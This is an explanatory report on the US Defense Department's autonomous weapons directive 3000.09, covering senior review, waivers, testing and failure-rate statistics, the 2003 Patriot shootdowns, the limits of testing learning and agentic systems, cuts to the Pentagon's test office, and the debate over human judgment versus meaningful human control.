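If the barge was the drone's only such mistake in 60 runs, and it made none in 20 runs after the correction, the officials now have to decide whether that record is acceptable. The answer probably depends on where the Navy plans to use the drone. The same error rate might be tolerable in open ocean but reckless in a strait full of ferries. The directive's rules on modified weapons refer to the "scope" of an earlier approval, which suggests that the officials could approve the drone for open ocean only.

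### When a modified weapon needs a new review

The scope of an approval matters again as soon as the Navy changes the drone. Under the 2023 text, a modified version of an approved weapon has to go through both reviews again if it differs substantially, so as to fall outside the original approval, in any of five respects:

- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments in which forces mean to use it
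- its intended targets
- the countermeasures that they expect from an enemy

Scharre calls this a particularly consequential addition, because it both requires new approval and indicates which kinds of change call for it.

Adding a third class of enemy boat to the drone's library would change its intended targets, and using the drone in the strait would change its environment. Either could require the Navy to start the review process again. A patch that stops the software from crashing presumably would not. Much of what engineers do to AI software falls between these cases. If they retrain the recognition system every month on new images, each version may differ only slightly from the last, but the version in use after two years may differ a great deal from the one the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially", and its comparison is with the approved version, so a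 conscientious programme office would keep measuring new versions against that one.

An enemy's adaptation is harder to deal with. Suppose the enemy disguises missile boats as trawlers with false superstructures and fits trawlers with dummy launchers. The expected countermeasures have changed substantially, but the drone has not, and the directive's rule is about modified versions of a weapon. On a literal reading, the Navy's monitoring team would have to catch the problem and order new tests, but the three officials would not have to review the drone again until engineers changed it in response.

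An older autonomous weapon may never have gone through senior review. If someone modifies it, the modified weapon needs the review unless its intended use is exempt.

### Waivers for urgent military need

If war instead broke out halfway through the drone's trials and the admiral commanding the region wanted 50 of them immediately, the Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't let the admiral request a waiver directly. The request has to come from one of the three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman, who would otherwise conduct the reviews. Only one of them needs to make the request, so the Deputy Secretary could in principle grant a waiver that the others opposed.

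The 2023 text does not define urgent military need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Human Rights Watch calls the waiver one of the significant loopholes kept from the original directive. Congress has since required the department to notify it of each waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A waiver can lift the two approvals and the findings that go with them, but the rest of the directive still applies, as it does to an exempt weapon. The admiral's 50 drones would still need a legal review from the Navy, but officials outside the Navy would not check them. That is a real loss, because an outside check is most needed when the people who want the weapon are in a hurry. On the other hand, few governments would accept a peacetime approval process with no exception for war.

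### A record of zero, up to 2022

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed to undergo the senior review. Human Rights Watch noted that researchers at the Congressional Research Service also knew of none that year. In May 2022 Horowitz, who had just become the Pentagon's first director of emerging capabilities policy, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022). He still thought the policy had so far succeeded in establishing a commitment to human judgment and responsible behaviour.

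Breaking Defense gave two possible explanations for the 2019 statement. Either no proposed weapon had the combination of features that triggers a review, or the Deputy Secretary had waived the review for those that did. Waivers would be consistent with the spokesperson's words, because a weapon with a waiver doesn't have to undergo review. But there is no positive evidence that any were granted, and there were several easier ways for a weapon to fall outside the process. Ship and base defences were largely exempt, the Pentagon classified the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile as semi-autonomous, and the more ambitious projects were still experiments.

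The services may also have avoided proposing such weapons. Horowitz recalls that before the 2023 revision, many people in the Pentagon believed the directive prohibited autonomous weapons. People who knew it did not prohibit them still had no clear way to start the review. If the services did avoid proposing them, confusion about the directive held back some weapons without any official having to refuse them. It is hard to know how many, because ideas dropped early leave no record.

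### What officials have said since 2023

The Pentagon stopped giving a figure at about the time it revised the directive. In January 2023 it told groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on these weapons, that it could not comment on specific weapons. That September a spokesperson gave DefenseScoop much the same answer and, when asked again, had nothing to add about systems that had gone through the process or were going through it. In November, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that a spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

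An unnamed senior Pentagon expert on autonomy and AI said a little more at a conference in August 2023, telling DefenseScoop, "We have started that [3000.09] process", but hesitated to elaborate because the matter was "not unclassified". The expert added that people were putting the rigour of the new version into practice. This might mean that a weapon had entered review, or only that the working group had begun to meet and field questions, which would fit Horowitz's remark that summer about the many conversations under way on different systems. The classification makes the first reading somewhat more likely, since there would be less reason to classify the existence of a working group that the published directive already describes. The shift from "none" to "no comment" is weak evidence for the same reading, because a department that had decided never to comment would give the same answer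 even if no weapon had entered review.

No public figures appear to exist for the number of reviews, approvals, refusals or waivers in 2024, 2025 or 2026. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. In June the Pentagon remained "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

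### Replicator

Replicator seemed the programme most likely to test the review. Hicks announced it in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years and counter China's military build-up. She said that Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. That is true, since a drone can fly itself without choosing anything to attack, and the directive would not cover an unarmed one at all. But her statement did not rule out that some of the drones would select their own targets.

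The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, had a leading role in carrying out Replicator. In February 2024 Aditi Kumar, its deputy director for strategy, policy and national security partnerships, said her team was working closely with the Pentagon's policy officials on how the directive applied. If a system needed review, she said, the two offices would "accelerate that review process" and make sure they were building the right checks. Her remarks, in DefenseScoop's *DIU consults Pentagon policy shop to move Replicator technology at ‘responsible speed’* (2024), are the fullest public account of how officials planned to apply the directive to Replicator. She did not name a weapon or say whether any had needed review.

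Accelerating the review could mean sensible steps such as involving the reviewers early and scheduling meetings promptly. The harder problem was that Replicator's planning and development overlapped. Kumar explained that planners at the regional command were still refining how they would use the drones while her office was choosing systems, adding autonomy and arranging tests. The senior review depends on a settled description of both the weapon and its use. For instance, whether a drone accounts for risks to non-targets depends on both its targeting software and where commanders send it. If either changes after the officials approve the combination, the one in use may no longer be the one they approved. Kumar seemed aware of this, since she said her team would go back to the policy office if needed.

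The advocacy group Public Citizen and 13 other organisations wrote to ask whether Replicator would involve autonomous lethal force, but the Pentagon declined to reply. The Pentagon may have submitted several Replicator weapons to the three officials for review, or it may have bought only drones that were semi-autonomous, exempt or unarmed.

The Pentagon has continued to speed up purchases since then. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 5 November 2026 is about buying and fielding faster and how legal reviews are routed. Vincent's (2026) account of the memo, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, mentions no change to the senior review.

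### What remains secret

The department keeps secret the names of any weapons the officials have reviewed, along with the officials' decisions and reasons. It did not explain to DefenseScoop why it would not comment. There are good reasons to hide some of this, because an enemy who knew which weapons could find targets without a radio link would know that jamming them was useless. The case for hiding the totals is weaker. The department released a total in 2019 and again in 2022, when it was zero, with no obvious harm. If only one or two weapons have been through the process, a total might help an enemy guess which they are, but that risk shrinks as the number grows.

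The number of refusals would be especially informative, but it could miss cases where a service expected to fail and withdrew its request or redesigned the weapon first. The working group exists partly to help services do this. Congress has ordered annual reports that must list approvals, refusals, waivers and pending reviews, with the first due by the end of 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024). The reports go to the defence committees, and the Pentagon may put the sensitive parts in a classified annex.

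## What testing and predictability does the directive demand?

The 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 requires testing even for weapons exempt from senior review. Testing and legal review are the main checks on a ship's automatic gun, for example, before it goes to sea.

Paragraph 1.2.a of the directive sets out what the tests must establish, and section 3 covers how to carry them out. Engineers verify that the weapon meets its specification and validate that it suits its purpose. Testers look for faults in developmental trials, while there is still time to fix them, and ordinary crews then use the weapon in operational trials under conditions resembling combat.

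### What the tests have to show

Together with training and doctrine, the tests must give "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, which is softer wording than in the version Carter signed in 2012. First, the weapon must function as anticipated in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who take practicable countermeasures. This is hard to test because a real enemy watches what the weapon does and tries something else, so a trial against a fixed set of decoys shows only that those decoys do not work. A good trial of the hypothetical Navy drone, which hunts missile boats within a set area of sea, would include a team playing the enemy, free to hang sheet metal on a trawler or hide a missile boat among ferries.

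The tests must also cover the requirement that the weapon keep an attack within the intended time, area and other limits, or else break off or request operator input. This is probably the easiest requirement to test, because it depends mostly on a clock and a position fix rather than on object recognition. The weapon can still fail to meet it, for instance if an enemy transmits false navigation signals and a drone calculates that it is inside its permitted area when it is ten miles outside. Staying inside that area restricts where a mistake can happen but does not make one less likely.

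Finally, the weapon must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Section 3 adds an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which arises when parts of a system, or several systems, interact in ways no designer planned. For example, two of the Navy's drones, each programmed to keep clear of the other, might push each other out of the box although each works perfectly alone. Testers can't write a specific test for behaviour nobody has thought of, so they can only run the complete system for long periods in varied conditions and investigate whatever looks odd. They can't test encounters with a rival's autonomous weapons this way because they don't have the rival's software.

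### Testing after the weapon enters service

After the first operational trials, the service has to keep collecting data and test any further changes to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. The directive describes software in terms of operating states, such as searching, tracking and attacking, and a matrix of permitted moves between them. A new state needs its own tests, as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation instructs. A change to the matrix may require new operational trials of the whole weapon. This is sensible because changing one line could let the Navy's drone go straight from searching to attacking without checking the target against its library of enemy boats.

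The service must also monitor the weapon in use and retest it when changes in its design or surroundings require it. For weapons with AI, testers have to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new input data, though the directive does not define "rapidly".

The duty to reprogram quickly conflicts with the duty to retest. The Navy's drone made 20 clean runs after engineers corrected its software. Its runs before the correction count as evidence about the corrected software only if the correction changed nothing else, which is hard to establish for software that learned its behaviour from examples.

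### No numerical pass mark

The directive sets no numerical threshold for any of these duties. It requires "rigorous" and "realistic" tests and "sufficiently robust" weapons. The closest it comes to a standard is the glossary's explanation of minimising failure, which refers only to "acceptable levels" of risk. Officials may still have set a minimum threshold for a particular weapon.

There is a decent case for not setting a single acceptable failure rate for all autonomous weapons. A jammer that briefly silences the wrong radar does far less harm than a missile that hits the wrong ship, so any single figure would be too strict for the jammer or too lax for the missile. But the directive could have required each programme to publish, or at least fix in advance, the failure rate it would accept. It does call for "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI parts of these weapons. For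 the AI, it calls for testable requirements that implement the department's ethical principles, one of which is reliability. Without a figure fixed beforehand, officials who want a weapon badly enough can find almost any test record acceptable.

### How many trials would be enough?

Suppose officials decide that one unintended engagement in 1,000 is the most they will accept, and suppose that every trial is independent and has the same probability of failure, *p*. The chance that *n* trials all pass is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean series, testers can work out how high *p* could be before such a series would become a 5% fluke. They solve

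(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 500 engagements at that rate |
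|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

The Navy drone's 20 runs without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in seven. Even a weapon that exactly meets the 1-in-1,000 standard has a 39% chance of failing at least once in 500 engagements, a number that an intense war could reach quickly.

Testing a $1 million missile 3,000 times would use up $3 billion of missiles. Even a weapon with half the permitted failure rate would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If it failed once, the testers would need about 4,700 trials in all to support the same conclusion.

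Besides counting test results, engineers can test a motor or a fuse separately and use physics to predict how it will behave in the cold. They can also concentrate their trials on the hardest conditions and run many more in simulation. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's operational test office, describes live testing across all combat scenarios as "simply not feasible" and presents simulation as the way to fill the gaps. Running more simulations doesn't make up for an inaccurate model, so the report also calls for testers to keep comparing the model's predictions with physical trials.

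War breaks the assumptions behind this arithmetic. The failure rate changes with weather, clutter and traffic, and because the enemy is looking for whatever makes the weapon fail. Failures also aren't independent. If 500 drones run the same software and meet the same new decoy, they will tend to fail or succeed together. An average of one failure in 1,000 could therefore mean a mistake every few weeks, or years without one followed by many in a single afternoon. A drone without a radio link may also sink the wrong boat without anyone on its own side finding out, so a clean service record can be misleading.

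### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Army's Patriot shows how this can happen with a weapon that had been in service for about two decades. On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

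The Royal Air Force inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found many causes. Patriot's computer classified objects partly by how they flew. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, were broad enough to cover the many types in use around the world, and the Tornado matched them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification transponder, which answers coded queries from friendly forces, had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler query. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider airspace.

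The battery's crew fired the missile themselves. They had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry judged that they had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the jet's path changed. A later Army study put the time available at under 10 seconds, which would make the crew's trust in the computer easier to understand. US Central Command concentrated on the transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, which casts doubt on the procedures.

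Two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook a Navy jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each one's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. Central Command's summary didn't explain why they all made the same mistake. Agreement between two batteries is much weaker evidence than it seems if both use the same classification software.

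Patriot performed well at its main task. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, of which eight succeeded and the ninth probably did. Of the 11 engagements by US units, two (18%) hit friendly aircraft. But the coalition flew 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units, which the Board estimated gave them millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If every unit had seen every flight once, the total would be about 2.5 million, and two mistakes would be an error rate of less than one in a million. Showing in advance that the rate was no higher than one in a million would have taken about three million encounters without a mistake. The failure rate per engagement is therefore the wrong measure for an air defence weapon in crowded skies, because most of the danger lies in encounters where the weapon should not fire.

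*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), the Army study that gave the shorter decision time, reviewed two decades of the Army's own assessments. A series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the software's errors but never tested whether they could. When it later tested revised software with crews who had trained until the summer of 2006, similar mistakes were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley thought poor training was partly to blame. The request to release the new software mostly omitted these problems.

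The 2023 text would have required several things that were missing in 2003, such as training that covers the limits of a weapon's autonomy. But it may not have stopped the military from deploying Patriot with a known fault. Patriot's use against incoming missiles would probably be exempt from senior review, and a service can test a weapon as required, find a fault, and still judge the risk acceptable. Horowitz told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders had every reason to want reliable weapons in 2003 too, since their own pilots' lives were at risk, yet Patriot was deployed with a known fault.

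Such misidentification still happens. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a Navy F/A-18F for a threat over the Red Sea and shot it down with an SM-2 missile. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), Navy officials considered the incident preventable despite the pressure of continuous missile and drone attacks. The Patriot cases also involved mistaken identity, but automation may not have played the same role in this one.

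### Can testers predict what a learning system will do?

Patriot's classification criteria were rules that an engineer could read and tighten. Many newer weapons instead use machine learning, in which a model develops its own procedure from many examples. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI with hand-written rules as ordinary software, with the usual difficulties. But it says traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many learned components.

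A model that recognises objects in images may have hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, few of which mean anything to a person. A small change in the input can change its answer. If the Navy's drone recognises a trawler at noon and at dusk, testers can't safely assume that it will do so in the glare of late afternoon, whereas they can assume that a motor that works at 10 and 30 degrees will work at 20. The guidebook also raises concerns about how often these systems change. For these reasons, a particular test result is weaker evidence for the general conclusion that a commander needs.

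The guidebook suggests involving testers from the start of development, writing requirements that they can actually test, and using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs of how a system behaves. A proof might show that the drone's software will never command a course outside its box as long as its position data are accurate. It's much harder to prove that the drone will never mistake a trawler for a missile boat, because nobody can write a complete mathematical definition of either. A CNAS report by Josh Wallin (2025) also called for repeated rounds of testing that keep pace with the technology. At the report's launch, Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned that competition with China could lead the department to cut testing short. He expected that systems fielded too fast would fail on the battlefield, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean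 Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

The difficulty grows with agentic AI, which chooses its own tools and sources and may keep a memory between tasks. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that a system repeats its behaviour and that evidence about it stays current. They concluded that agentic systems weaken all eight. An error at one step becomes the input to the next, so variation that is harmless in a single answer can build up over a long task.

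Their study concerns software for command posts, which is far more complex than a munition that recognises two kinds of boat. But it exposes a gap in the directive's retesting duties, which depend on someone being able to tell when a weapon has changed. An agent with a memory changes slightly from week to week, even if no engineer has touched it, and nobody could list all its operating states in a matrix. Monitoring might catch the change, though perhaps only after the agent has done something unexpected.

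Richard and colleagues think that testers could still establish narrower claims about such systems as methods mature: that a system behaves acceptably within a bounded mission, that it cannot break certain constraints while running, or that its results vary by a known amount from one run to the next. They also propose giving test evidence an expiry date. Both ideas fit the directive reasonably well. A commander who keeps the Navy's drone to one stretch of sea for two hours needs to know only how that version behaves there, against the boats and tricks the enemy is using now. Testers have some hope of establishing that, but very little of showing that the drone can tell a missile boat from a trawler anywhere.

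### The office that checks the tests

The services that want the weapons also run most of these trials. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation provides independent judgement. Congress created the director's office, DOT&E, in 1983 after scandals over badly tested weapons. Under the directive, the office oversees the standards for realistic trials and approves the test plans of major programmes. It judges whether the weapons on its oversight list have passed, and directs data collection and much of the retesting after a weapon enters service.

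In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support, according to the Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet*. He expected to save $300 million a year. In the order, he called some of the office's work redundant and said it slowed delivery of the best systems to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

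The office has since recovered some of its posts. Figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), add up to 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. A letter from members of the armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites the same audit for a fall from 126 to 30, so the size of the original cut depends on which posts one counts. The oversight list fell from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025.

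The auditors found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to the lawmakers' letter, staff had trouble for about two months accessing test data that a contractor had managed for them, and the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026.

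A weapon that drops off the list still has to undergo every test in section 3, but the service buying it judges the results. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 "middle tier" efforts, which use a fast track for prototyping and fielding that would suit many new drones. Two former directors of the office warned in War on the Rocks (2025) of the risks of fielding software-defined weapons without rigorous testing. The auditors, who don't share the former directors' obvious attachment to the institution, reached similar conclusions about its capacity.

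The office's budget may fall further. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) shows $336.1 million for operational test and evaluation in 2026 and a request for $112.4 million in 2027, a cut of two-thirds. Over the same period, planned spending on all research, development and testing rises from $210 billion to $344 billion. The department's guidebook recommends bringing testers in early and repeating trials with each new version, which would take more of their time. The Senate committee's defence bill would also give the office new duties on autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

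## What does "appropriate levels of human judgment" mean?

Testing can show how a weapon is likely to behave, but it can't settle how much of the decision to attack should be left to a person. The directive's standard for this is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper the United States wrote for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, gives the fullest official explanation of the phrase. The talks operate by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. The paper discusses the directive's 2012 text, but the phrase has not changed since.

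### The phrase, word by word

The requirement applies to a weapon's design, which must *allow* human judgment. A separate paragraph of the Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to act with "appropriate care" and within the law. A commander who launches a well-designed drone without looking at the map breaks the rule about care, even though the drone meets the design requirement.

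The United States calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" because no fixed level of judgment suits every situation. The right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the setting, and even between functions of one weapon. For instance, a computer might be better at timing the launch of an interceptor, while a person decides whether to switch the system on. Sometimes less human involvement is more appropriate. The paper gives the examples of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner, and predicts more such cases as the technology improves. The amount of judgment the directive requires could therefore shrink over time even if its text stays the same.

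Patriot is an awkward example because it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The software was at fault as well as the operators, but the paper concludes that operator error often causes such accidents and that better training could prevent them.

The word "levels" makes judgment a matter of degree, and more than one person can exercise it. In Horowitz's account of Phalanx, a commander authorises its use to protect the ship, and an operator switches it to automatic. Neither considers any particular missile, but Horowitz counts both decisions as human judgment.

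The word "judgment" matters to the United States mainly because it differs from "control". The 2018 paper describes a hypothetical operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but reflexively presses a button whenever it recommends a strike. That operator exercises "little, if any, judgment". Conversely, automating basic tasks can give the operator more time to understand the wider situation. The paper also cites an Air Force system that takes the controls from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground, then hands them back. That case is fairly easy because no pilot wants to hit the ground, whereas a commander often needs to think about whether to attack a particular truck.

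Human judgment "over the use of force" need not cover each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that people must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Someone has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which "can then operate autonomously".

People can also limit a weapon's choices in advance. The United States gives the example of a weapon that can operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex. Since the whole complex is a lawful target, the commander would use the weapon much as an artillery officer shells an area. Another weapon might attack only things that emit a signal generally found on military equipment but not on civilian objects. Neither weapon has to make legal judgments. According to the paper, the directive's wording reflects "a deliberate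 decision to permit weapons" that make programmed "decisions" about targeting.

The directive refers to the judgment of commanders and operators, but on this reading engineers also have an important role, because they choose the stored signals and decide how closely a new one has to match. Their choices become part of a commander's judgment only if the commander understands them. This is presumably one reason the directive requires training, as well as controls that show which actions the operator must take and which the weapon will take by itself.

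### Why "human in the loop" is a misreading

The directive does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who selects or approves each target, although people often say it does. Horowitz points out that the phrase appears nowhere in the document and says that the drafters left it out on purpose. The Congressional Research Service likewise says that the requirement for human judgment does not put a human in the loop. The senior review is further evidence, because the Pentagon would not need a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets if a person had to select every target.

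Horowitz gives some examples of what would be enough human judgment. In the first, a commander authorises force and an operator launches an air-to-air missile where communications don't work. The missile then searches for a target with its own AI vision software, and nobody can overrule it. Horowitz considers this equivalent to firing one of today's radar-guided missiles, except that the seeker is smarter. A harder case is an uncrewed jet that a commander sends into a war zone to find and shoot down enemy bombers. That commander would be accountable for the jet's use of force. An autonomous tank is harder still because it could meet so many different situations and targets, so Horowitz expects it to need far more oversight and a narrower mission.

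His rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine an autonomous weapon working well without weakening human accountability. The rule is sensible, but the human decision covers more with each example. The person who fires the missile may have a good idea of what is in front of it, while the person who sends out the jet is authorising a series of attacks whose time, place and number are still unknown.

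Horowitz's reading fits the directive's text better than the stricter one in *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a Lieber Institute article by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani. The article says that commanders and operators must be able to understand a weapon's functions, intervene in them and override them when necessary. Horowitz's missile would fail that test. The stricter reading has some support in the AI principles that the Department of Defense incorporated into the directive in 2023, which call for an ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. But the principles don't say that a person must be able to do this in mid-flight. The rule on time and area also lets a weapon either end an attack by itself or seek operator input, which would make little sense if every weapon needed a working link to its operator.

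Horowitz blames some of the confusion on officials who use "the loop" in two senses. In the broad sense, a human is always in the loop because someone authorises the mission and sends forces into the field. In the narrow sense, being in the loop means supervising an individual weapon. He would like officials to drop the expression and talk about human responsibility for the use of force. The exception is nuclear weapons, where the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to carrying out the president's decisions to start or end their use.

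The difference between judgment and control can matter in a contract. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the government cut ties with it. OpenAI then reached an agreement with the Pentagon. According to *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026), the reported wording bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". But the directive requires human *judgment*, and the United States has argued for years that the two are different. On a literal reading, then, the directive would trigger very little of the clause's restriction. A more generous reader could take "human control" as shorthand for whatever the directive does require.

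### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners and governments prefer a standard of "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for an informal expert meeting that preceded the formal UN talks, Roff and Moyes trace the idea to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that someone who presses "fire" because a computer suggests it, without understanding what is happening, does not have substantial control.

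The second premise is nearly the same as the American example of the operator who reflexively presses a button. The example is a good argument against treating manual control as sufficient, but campaigners added "meaningful" partly to avoid that mistake. Human Rights Watch prefers the word "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act of carrying it out. A commander could correctly judge that an attack should stop but have no way to stop it.

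A deeper disagreement concerns who makes the decision to attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) want human control to ensure that a moral agent, not an artificial one, takes decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. The United States agrees that machines are not moral agents, but argues that the people who use a weapon therefore remain responsible for what it does, and that a missile that "selects" a programmed target has not taken over a human decision. This is a fair answer to the worry that nobody would be accountable. It is a less convincing answer to the concern that a moral agent should make the decision, because a person can be responsible for a death without having considered whether that particular individual should die.

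Supporters of meaningful human control disagree about how much is needed, and the strictest would have a person approve every strike. *Human-Machine Interfaces* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes three widely accepted kinds of control: over the weapon's parameters, over the environment where forces use it, and through interaction between people and the machine during use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, takes a fairly moderate position. An automatic transcript of UN talks, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records its delegate as saying that the law does not necessarily require direct control over a weapon, but that people must control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC would make several kinds of limit compulsory but proposes no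 maximum area or duration.

The United States rejected the phrase partly on legal grounds. In its statement on *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), the US delegation said that the law of war does not require "human control" as such. The law requires forces to distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction), to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military gain (proportionality), and to take feasible precautions. Human control may help forces meet these requirements, but in the American view it isn't an end in itself.

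Horowitz also objects on practical grounds that "meaningful human control" implies a degree of supervision that many existing guided weapons don't meet, let alone unguided ones. The United States had made a similar point using the HARM anti-radar missile and the SMArt 155 artillery shell, both of which sense a programmed category of target and steer themselves towards it. The objection works against a rule that someone must approve every strike, but much less well against the ICRC's version, because a gunner who knows where a shell will land and what is there controls its effects even without being able to call it back.

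At the Geneva talks in March 2026, the US delegation rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella, but many other delegations thought this too weak to protect civilians. In American papers on the law of war, "good faith" already described how a commander should assess the information available at the time. A commander who honestly trusted a faulty weapon could meet that part of the test, so protection against such a mistake would have to come mainly from the requirement of "care".

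At the session that ended in September, the chair's draft had changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations transcript, Israel welcomed the change because some readers might take the older wording to require continuous human control over the weapon. Canada preferred the older wording but could accept the new one. It said people use judgment to work out how much control a situation needs and whether that control should be direct or indirect. Bangladesh feared that allowing indirect control would make human involvement "merely remote or procedural".

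Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) accepted "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as an alternative to "meaningful human control", provided that a treaty banned weapons that inherently lack it. Others still prefer the original phrase. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) argues that the Pentagon itself should adopt meaningful human control, and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, urged states to act now to preserve it. Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) reported that the United States was expected that week to oppose opening negotiations on a binding treaty.

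### Thirty minutes over a 10-kilometre square

Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy air-defence radars and releases a munition over an area 10 kilometres square. It circles for up to 30 minutes, scanning for signals that match a stored library of military radars, and dives on the first match. If it finds none, it destroys itself. Under the directive, it is an autonomous weapon because a type of radar is not a specific target group, and the Pentagon would have needed to put it through senior review before fielding it.

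The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) discusses this kind of use, in which a weapon attacks specific targets that the commander did not know about when activating it. The paper considers it potentially lawful and compares it to laying anti-tank mines across a mountain pass without knowing which tanks will come. The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) sets out what the commander should take into account:

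- which civilians and civilian objects will be in the area during those 30 minutes
- how reliably the weapon picks out military targets
- what harm it could do to civilians when it hits a real one
- how many military targets are likely to be there
- how well any precautions would work

On the American reading, the commander has to study the square, know the weapon's test record, and decide that the likely gain justifies the likely harm. After launch, no one has to approve the radar the munition finds.

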